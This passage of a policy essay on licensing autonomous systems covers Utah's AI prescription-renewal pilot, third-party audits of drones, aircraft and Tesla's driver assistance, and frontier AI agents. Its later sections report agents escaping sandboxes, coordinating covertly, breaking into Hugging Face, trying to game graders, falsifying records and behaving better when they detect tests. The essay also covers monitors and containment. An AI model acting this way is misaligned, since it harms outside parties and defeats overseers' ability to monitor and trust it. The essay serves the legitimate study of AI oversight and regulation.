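The signed list has 192 entries, including common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and contraception. The state has since removed two. One was flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The other was butalbital, a habit-forming barbiturate that was listed even though the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the AI will not handle addictive substances.

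The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. As signed, it required a doctor to approve each of the first 250 patients' renewals before the renewal reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards, and from then on they would check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter rule for leaving the first phase. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second phase.

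This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of cholesterol drugs would provide very little evidence about blood thinners. But about 40 of the remaining drugs are in the signed list's cardiovascular class. If the state treats that class as one group, 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug, and some drugs might not appear. Even 250 renewals without a dangerous mistake would show only that such mistakes happen in fewer than about one in 83 renewals.

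The agreement also lists measures of success, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but gives no pass mark for any of them. The office says its clinical pilots ordinarily must meet a numerical agreement rate. Unless it publishes the rate for this pilot, outsiders cannot tell whether Doctronic has earned less supervision.

Doctronic must report every month on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often it agrees with doctors, and include a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. The office must by law audit the pilot and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The first term ends in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision.

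### Results so far

After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In cases where doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

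Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the state's figures for the first five months, which come from a small sample. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the recommendations the first doctor rejected, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two approved. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed 69 per cent of the time and otherwise considered it too cautious.

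The method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the AI. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they might have missed a problem that the AI had not asked about. The state has started an independent review, and the American College of Physicians warned in June 2026 that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

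A co-founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the system that later works without doctors will be less cautious than the one they checked in the first phase. Utah's agreement does not require the count of 250 to restart after such a change. A change control plan would be useful here, but the agreement covers only state rules. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

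In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. They argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because doctors were still approving every renewal. Their approval addresses the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later ones. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

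### Licensing AI as clinicians are licensed

Utah is also considering whether to license clinical AI somewhat as it licenses doctors. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, lists this as one of four possible long-term models. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it during a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then enforce professional rules. These stages resemble a doctor's path from medical school to supervised practice and then to oversight by a board.

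The current pilot shows why someone might want to license the AI itself. Every renewal goes out under a doctor's name and licence, but in the signed agreement the state promises not to discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must have malpractice insurance or cover such claims itself. Even so, once doctors stop approving each renewal, a bad decision may put nobody's professional licence at risk, whereas the state could suspend a licence held by the AI.

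The strongest objection is that a medical licence is far too broad to serve as a model. An American doctor's licence generally does not specify a specialty, so a dermatologist may be legally allowed to perform heart surgery. Hospitals and insurers would prevent this, and the dermatologist would know not to try. However, an AI system may answer confidently on a subject it handles badly, so its licence needs to state its limits in advance. A separate licence for each task would meet the objection, but would resemble evidence-based licensure more than a medical licence.

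Medical regulators have not yet accepted either version. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June, a representative of the national federation of state medical boards said its guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a clinician. The federation had written no rules for autonomous use.

### Limits that are easy and hard to enforce

Altitude and drug names make good limits because a machine can check them without judgement. A drone can measure its height and stop climbing at its limit, and its log can later show whether it exceeded that limit. Prescription software can reject any drug that is not on the permitted list.

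Population density depends on the map used to calculate it. Egis' *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* describes how a finer map can raise the calculated density. Suppose a farmhouse with six residents stands in an otherwise empty square kilometre. On a map with one-kilometre squares, the density is 6 people per square kilometre. On a map with 200-metre squares, it is 150 in the square that contains the house. The inspection aircraft's assurance level would rise from II to III with the same six residents. An authority therefore has to specify the map as well as the density.

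Even a good map will not show that 30 people have come to pick fruit this week. The authority can require the operator to ask the farmer or send an observer as an enforceable condition of the licence, but people may still arrive after the observer has left.

Medical AI has the same problem with unusual patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy records may not show a new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The AI can ask, but the patient may not know or may not think to mention it. The memorandum argues that full medical records would add only modest safety, because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is unconvincing, because the list includes metformin, statins and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and the memorandum itself names kidney,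 liver and thyroid tests among the useful information that pharmacy records lack.

For some riskier drugs, the office proposed conditions that are easier to check than whether a patient is ordinary, which software can't verify. Patients taking certain blood thinners would see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. Those taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. Software can verify that these test results exist and how old they are.

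Applying such conditions to everyone would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It therefore recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but patients may decline both.

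## Third-party review: independence, access and cost

Companies that want permission supply most of the evidence for it. Doctronic's own doctors judged its renewals, and Waymo's researchers calculate Waymo's crash rates. Their results may well be right, but an authority needs some way to check them.

An outside reviewer has less reason to want a particular answer and may not share the developer's assumptions. The National Research Council committee recommends a third party when customers lack the time or expertise to examine a dependability case themselves, and wants that party to demonstrate its independence. It cites as precedents the licensed engineers who inspect aircraft for airworthiness and the bodies that inspect European railways.

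### What a reviewer can check

Suppose a reviewer receives the report on the survey drone's camera tests. The easiest check is to confirm that the report exists, that someone responsible signed it and that it covers the right software version. This check can catch missing work, but a worthless report would pass.

A reviewer who checks the argument asks whether the tests support the claim that a drone's camera detects people, and may notice that everyone in the tests wore an orange vest. This check requires access to the full case and knowledge of the technology. Repeating the tests also requires the drone and a field, but it lets the reviewer choose people's clothes and positions and so find failures that the developer missed or left out.

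"Independently reviewed" could mean any of these, so an authority should ask exactly what the reviewer did. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off its safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports.

### Assessors, authorities and auditors

UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment of the safety case as well as the developer's own checks. The assessor judges whether the case meets the standard, including whether its arguments are sound. The assessor may work for the same company, as long as the product's developers do not control the assessment. An in-house assessment like this is better than having engineers assess their own work, but it isn't third-party review.

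In Europe, a government authority decides whether to approve a vehicle, and technical services, often private testing companies, carry out many of the tests. The authority designates these services and remains responsible for the approval, but the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the service that tests its vehicle. A private auditor outside this system cannot refuse approval, and its client decides what it may see and often what the public learns.

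In November 2025 Waymo announced the results of two such private audits by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company. One compared Waymo's remote assistance, in which staff answer queries that cars send in ambiguous situations, with good industry practice. The other compared its programme for building safety cases with criteria from UL 4600.

Both audits examined procedures, so they give some assurance that Waymo has a sensible method for deciding when its software is ready. They did not independently establish that a particular software release was safe in a particular city. That same autumn, Waymo's cars in Austin were driving past stopped school buses, a problem that an audit of procedures could easily miss. Teoh and colleagues examined outcomes by comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo does not appear to have published an outside check of the evidence and argument for a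 given release.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution inspections in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

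About half of the plants kept the ordinary system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to do back-checks, which repeated a random sample of the readings. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, they reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, when about 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

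The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Back-checks are a powerful deterrent, though. If an auditor reports ten false readings and engineers repeat one reading in five at random, the chance that they miss all ten is only 11 per cent.

The result probably transfers to the parts of a dependability case that someone can measure again, such as braking distances, labels on training images or whether a car stops for a school bus. It transfers less well to the argument, because two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a list of hazards is complete, whereas an engineer with a pollution meter can show that an auditor's reading was false. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few firms can assess a driverless car.

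Some of the Gujarat system would still be practical. The authority could choose the auditor and pay it from a fund to which developers contribute, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the checks. To test auditors' judgement, the authority could occasionally give them a case with planted faults. These measures would remove auditors' main reason to overlook obvious hazards, but they wouldn't prove that auditors are good at finding unfamiliar ones.

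### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had designed MCAS so that each activation relied on a single sensor.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but it delegates much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays and manages them. A 2020 congressional investigation cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents in this role had perceived undue pressure.

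The FAA also depended on Boeing for information. Boeing first intended MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements.

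Even reviewers under no pressure could have approved a system based on an outdated description, so better independence would not have been enough without a duty to tell the FAA about significant changes. A law passed in December 2020 addressed both problems by giving the FAA a say in who may fill the delegated roles, forbidding managers to interfere with the people in those roles, and requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

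The FAA continued to delegate certification work. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Airliners also became very safe while the FAA relied on delegation, so delegation can work. It is most dangerous when a function is new and only the developer understands it, as is the case for much of an autonomous system.

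### Europe's decision on Tesla

Tesla's FSD (Full Self-Driving) Supervised can steer, accelerate and brake on many kinds of road, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. It is driver assistance, so the UN's new rules for driverless vehicles do not cover it. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026.

Parts of the system do not fit the existing rules, so RDW used Article 39 of the European Union's vehicle approval regulation, an exemption for new technology. *ADAS L2 developments*, a set of RDW slides (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), lists the conditions, which together require something close to a small dependability case. The manufacturer must explain why its technology is incompatible with the rules, describe how it will keep safety at least at the level the rules provide, and submit test results that prove it.

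According to Electrek (2026), the test programme covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on European roads, 13,000 customer rides and 4,500 track scenarios. Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. In 2024 it told RDW that greater use of the system "leads to safer roads" (Reuters, *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*). Independent researchers told Reuters that the American statistics Tesla gave regulators were misleading, partly because they compared Tesla crashes severe enough to deploy airbags with a national rate that included much milder ones.

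RDW replied that it does not rely on marketing claims. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes more than 3,000 hours of testing by RDW itself, including over 1,000 test runs. RDW's experts also checked how Tesla had collected its European data and reviewed the statistical analysis, which compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it. RDW therefore did all three kinds of checking, much more than an audit of procedures.

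Outsiders cannot tell how well the system did because RDW has not published the results. If the results showed that it had passed 1,000 independent and similar runs, the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate below about 3 in 1,000 runs. RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems in April and "at least as safe" in June, but gave no figures for either claim.

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, whoever is at fault, and at that rate there would be about ten injury crashes in 24 million kilometres. The true number could be much lower because Dutch roads and supervised driving differ from Waymo's conditions, but readers need to know which incidents "relevant" excludes.

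### The objections and the vote

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for evidence that the system adds safety beyond compulsory features such as automatic emergency braking. It also asks about tests at night and in other countries, and about drivers who come to trust the system too much after weeks or months.

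RDW's comparison with recent Teslas could show whether the system adds safety beyond the compulsory features, since those cars already have them. But if trained test drivers supervised the system, the results would be weak evidence of how well an ordinary owner would supervise it after six months. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe shows how badly a safety argument can fail when it relies on a person to keep watching a machine that usually works.

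ETSC also argues that some functions break UN rules, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). Tesla's system originally let drivers set a speed up to 50 per cent above the limit. In July, the Belgian road safety group Johanna.be tested it on 29 stretches of road in Brussels with a limit of 30 kilometres an hour. The system exceeded the limit on 16 of them, at an average of 44 kilometres an hour. The test was small, but the group needed only a car and a route, and anyone can repeat a test of visible behaviour once a product is on sale.

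France, Germany and other countries pressed Tesla for changes. In November Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, reduced the margin for speeding from 50 to 10 per cent, introduced earlier attention warnings, and required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres an hour. RDW approved the changes. ETSC still objects to any margin for speeding. Other governments obtained restrictions that RDW had not considered necessary, which is a good argument for letting more reviewers see a case.

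The Dutch approval covers the whole EU only if at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, support it. If they rejected it, the Dutch approval would end within six months. According to SicurAUTO.it, eleven other countries had already recognised the approval nationally, though Italy still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

After a postponement reported in Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), the committee was due to consider the matter on 15 December. France, which had been one of the main doubters, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Ta Nea's *Tesla* (2026), and also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Approval looked likely because ETSC knew of no Article 39 proposal that the committee had ever rejected, but approval in a closed meeting would leave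 ETSC's questions about the evidence unanswered.

### Publication, trade secrets and security

RDW says that publishing details of its assessment would harm Tesla's trade secrets. Kirkham and Mannes report in *Sous la pression de Tesla, les régulateurs européens gardent secrètes les données* that Tesla had been asking RDW since late 2024 to keep the documents confidential. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor who helped develop European rules on automated driving, told them he saw no reason to withhold the information.

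Companies have legitimate secrets. The National Research Council committee was reluctant to force developers to reveal proprietary information, and accepted that publishing the full case for a defence system would not be sensible. A published case could also help an attacker, for example by revealing exactly which false satellite signal would defeat the survey drone's safety unit.

The committee thought people often overrate secrecy. If buyers can't judge quality before they buy, a company gains little by making a safer product, and quality may fall across the market. Secrecy also prevents other experts from finding mistakes. The committee wanted customers to distrust any dependability claim that the developer would not let an independent third party evaluate.

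A reasonable compromise would be to give the authority and its reviewers access to everything, and to publish the claims, operating limits, test methods, results and remaining doubts. Tesla's competitors would learn little about its software from a table of crashes and kilometres by type of road. The table would need fixed definitions, because the committee expected companies forced to publish defect rates to carefully redefine "defect". The authority should still keep its upcoming test scenarios secret.

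### Whether review can stay affordable

The National Research Council committee's rule of thumb is that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it. For a case that costs £5 million, the rule allows up to £500,000 for review, which would pay for 500 days at £1,000 a day. If the case has 500 steps, reviewers could spend a day on each, enough to examine most arguments but not to repeat many tests.

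Cases for learning systems can partly meet the rule through sampling. If one label in 100 in the training data is wrong, a random sample of 300 labels has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, whether the data contain a million labels or a billion. For the same chance of finding a fault that affects one label in 10,000, the reviewer would need a sample of about 30,000.

The Tesla approval shows why the ratio can mislead. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, 1.6 million kilometres of driving would take 32,000 hours, so RDW's 3,000 hours of testing are roughly a tenth of the driving time. Hours of driving are a crude measure of cost, and the ratio looks good partly because road data is expensive to collect. A developer could meet the rule by spending heavily on data while leaving the argument impossible to follow.

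Gouweleeuw and Mostert point out that end-to-end driving systems cannot always keep to fixed limits, and that traditional tests of them are hard to repeat. Reviewers therefore need more runs to learn the same amount, and they cannot save work by examining perception and planning separately.

Updates are probably the bigger problem. If each full review costs a tenth as much as building the original case, reviewing ten updates will cost as much as building the case did, and a company that releases software every month will make ten updates in less than a year. Reviewers can skip any part that an update clearly doesn't change, but after the developer retrains a single large model, there may be no part they can skip. An affordable review would then have to rely mainly on automated tests that the authority controls and can rerun on every version.

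## Whether general-purpose AI agents can be licensed in this way

A regulator can test a driverless car at the one job it does. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and works through many steps to finish a task. The same agent may book flights and rewrite a bank's accounting software. A limited licence needs a stated task, operating limits that someone can enforce, tests that resemble real use, a system that stays the same long enough for the evidence to apply, and a reviewer with access to the system. An agent in a narrow job could meet most of these conditions, but the most capable agents meet very few when their use is unrestricted.

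### Stating the task and enforcing the limits

A hypothetical agent checks a company's invoices against its orders and prepares payments for a clerk to approve. It can read two databases and add payments of up to £5,000 to a queue, and it has no internet connection. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so the authority does not have to trust the model to respect them. The argument still has weak points. The clerk may approve everything without looking, and a dishonest supplier could hide instructions to the agent in an invoice.

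A general-purpose agent is useful because it has many tools, and a tool that runs programs can do almost anything a program can. Telling the agent to keep to its task is a weak limit. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes press reports that OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, partly because it went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The limits therefore have to come from the software around the model. Unlike the survey drone, which never looks for a gap in its fence, the agent is good at finding flaws in software, and the surrounding software has to withstand that.

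### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in these tests, apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

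Like Uber's test car, these tests relied almost entirely on one protection, which was the sandbox. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, so the assumption that it would hold had some evidence behind it, but the agents used flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI had also run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

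A second assumption was that each agent would work alone. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached separately, partly because some risked their own tasks to run experiments that gave the others information. An authority that had tested one agent in isolation would have underestimated what 1,200 could do together.

The tests contributed to the failure. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked.

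OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. A licence would therefore have to cover the whole configured system, because evidence about the bare model is of little use in judging the product, and vice versa. A hundredfold fall would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. So few agents might never have found each other, though this is a guess.

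OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The company then restructured its research systems to keep models in training off the live internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through another gap, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) advised against relying on sandboxes alone and described several layers of protection. An authority would want to know whether one flaw could defeat several of those layers.

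### When the model recognises the test

Test results support a claim about real use only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run cleaner during them. A language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it identified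 the situation as a test and more common if it did not. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would persist outside the tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it classifies the situation as real and in 0.1 per cent when it classifies it as a test. If it correctly classifies nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of about 0.6 per cent. In ordinary use, which it rarely mistakes for a test, the rate will be nearly 5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would make the testers' estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.6 per cent.

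The problem is more evident in later models. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the conversations its automated auditor ran. In the Hugging Face incident, agents spent days trying to satisfy a check on their methods that OpenAI had never switched on. Anthropic's figure counts only what the model wrote down. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* (2026) cites unnamed sources, first quoted by Axios, who said that some advanced internal models showed signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. If that is right, a low count of such remarks could mean either that the model doesn't recognise tests or that it no longer mentions them.

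Tests can also miss failures because they are shorter than real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI built new tests from these failures, but it could do so only after people had used the model for real work.

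### Keeping the system the same

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires fresh evidence for a robot's licence after a material change. The same rule would be strict for AI agents because they can change often. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, and a change to an agent's instructions or tools can matter as much as a new model.

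An authority could require the invoice agent's developer to freeze the model, instructions and tools, and to apply again before changing any of them. The agent's behaviour could still change because of what it reads. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking an outside company was unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and continued, though it had not been updated. An agent that reads only invoices has far fewer chances to encounter such a message than one that reads the whole internet.

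### How developers argue that a model is safe

Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are a recent idea. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer can make into four types: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) outlined the structure of such arguments and warned that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, a full case would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

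One of the fullest published cases is Anthropic's October 2025 pilot sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4. The report concludes that there is a very low but not negligible risk of the model autonomously taking harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic based this partly on moderate confidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not consider these two arguments sufficient, so the report also explains why each of the main ways such harm could happen, such as the model inserting flaws into code, is unlikely. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning.

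The report lets outsiders see which step they dispute, as a dependability case should. The first step to fail will be the argument that a model is unable to do something, because it stops holding when models improve. By July 2026, METR had found that agents falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but they affected the records a reviewer would rely on.

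A safety case also applies only to a given context, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes. This suits general-purpose agents badly, because the developer must either name one context and cover only a small part of what people do with the product, or name all of them and defend a claim about nearly everything.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that such practices would be rough at first and that companies should use them anyway, find the problems and revise them. He thought mature methods could take decades to develop. The argument is persuasive as a case for learning through use but less persuasive as a basis for licensing, because an authority that licenses a system using rough practices accepts the risk while those practices are being improved.

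### OpenAI's conditions for training

On 28 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took a much stronger position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). It said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error with rewards, and it can reward cheating by mistake. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power.

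The guidelines ask for evidence about training, containment and monitoring:

- **Training.** Developers review the training tasks and the graders so as not to reward cheating. They track how often the model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further progress, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) explains. Automated graders may not see the model's reasoning, because training on it could teach the model to hide its intentions.
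- **Containment.** Developers use models from the training run itself to attack the sandbox and look for gaps. They store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜, 2026) describes the procedure for approving a training run. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new problem might invalidate it, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and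 publishes its findings.

The dissent report is close to the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the guidelines include a plan to pause when the case breaks down, which few safety cases in older industries have. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. Mowshowitz thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would still not produce a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He is probably right, since many of the items are good practices, and a developer could follow all of them without being able to show that the risk is low.

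By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. This looks like staged licensing in which the company approves its own models.

### Who can look and who can refuse

Outside reviewers gained more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. The main conclusion, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

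The Hugging Face investigation shows how much such access depends on the company. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They received over a thousand full transcripts, far too many to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It stands by its conclusions but admits that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again. Auditors whom factories choose and pay face a stronger form of this pressure.

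Embedded evaluators would make this access permanent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic committed to this on its own and OpenAI promised to follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These evaluators could notice a problem like the message board while it was still small, but the promise does not let them stop a training run.

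The laws and bills are mostly about audits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification give developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits of developers. California's existing transparency law for frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

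The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with part of its AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. They also send a safety report to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but developers do not need its approval to release one.

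None of these measures grants a licence. SB 813's certificates would have come closest, but a developer without one could still have released its model and would have lacked only a legal defence.

Most of these duties also concern released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack.

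### Licensing uses, licensing developers, or neither

The case for licensing narrow uses is that authorities already have the tools for it. They could set limits on the invoice agent like those in Utah's prescription pilot. They could freeze the version, cap the loss from any one mistake and extend the licence as the operating record grew, though the record would only provide evidence about errors common enough to appear in it. The objections are that companies would need an enormous number of licences to cover what people now do with one general-purpose agent, and that a licence for a use does not cover a model still in training.

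The second objection is the main argument for licensing developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. One team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not realise how significant this behaviour was. An audit of the company's safety management, like the one in the UN's rules for driverless vehicles, might have found that weakness. The authority could also require proof that monitors work before each large training run, and could order a pause.

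The industry has moved some way towards this idea. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor the model. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). It would also measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that would test models before release (Business Standard,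 *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026).

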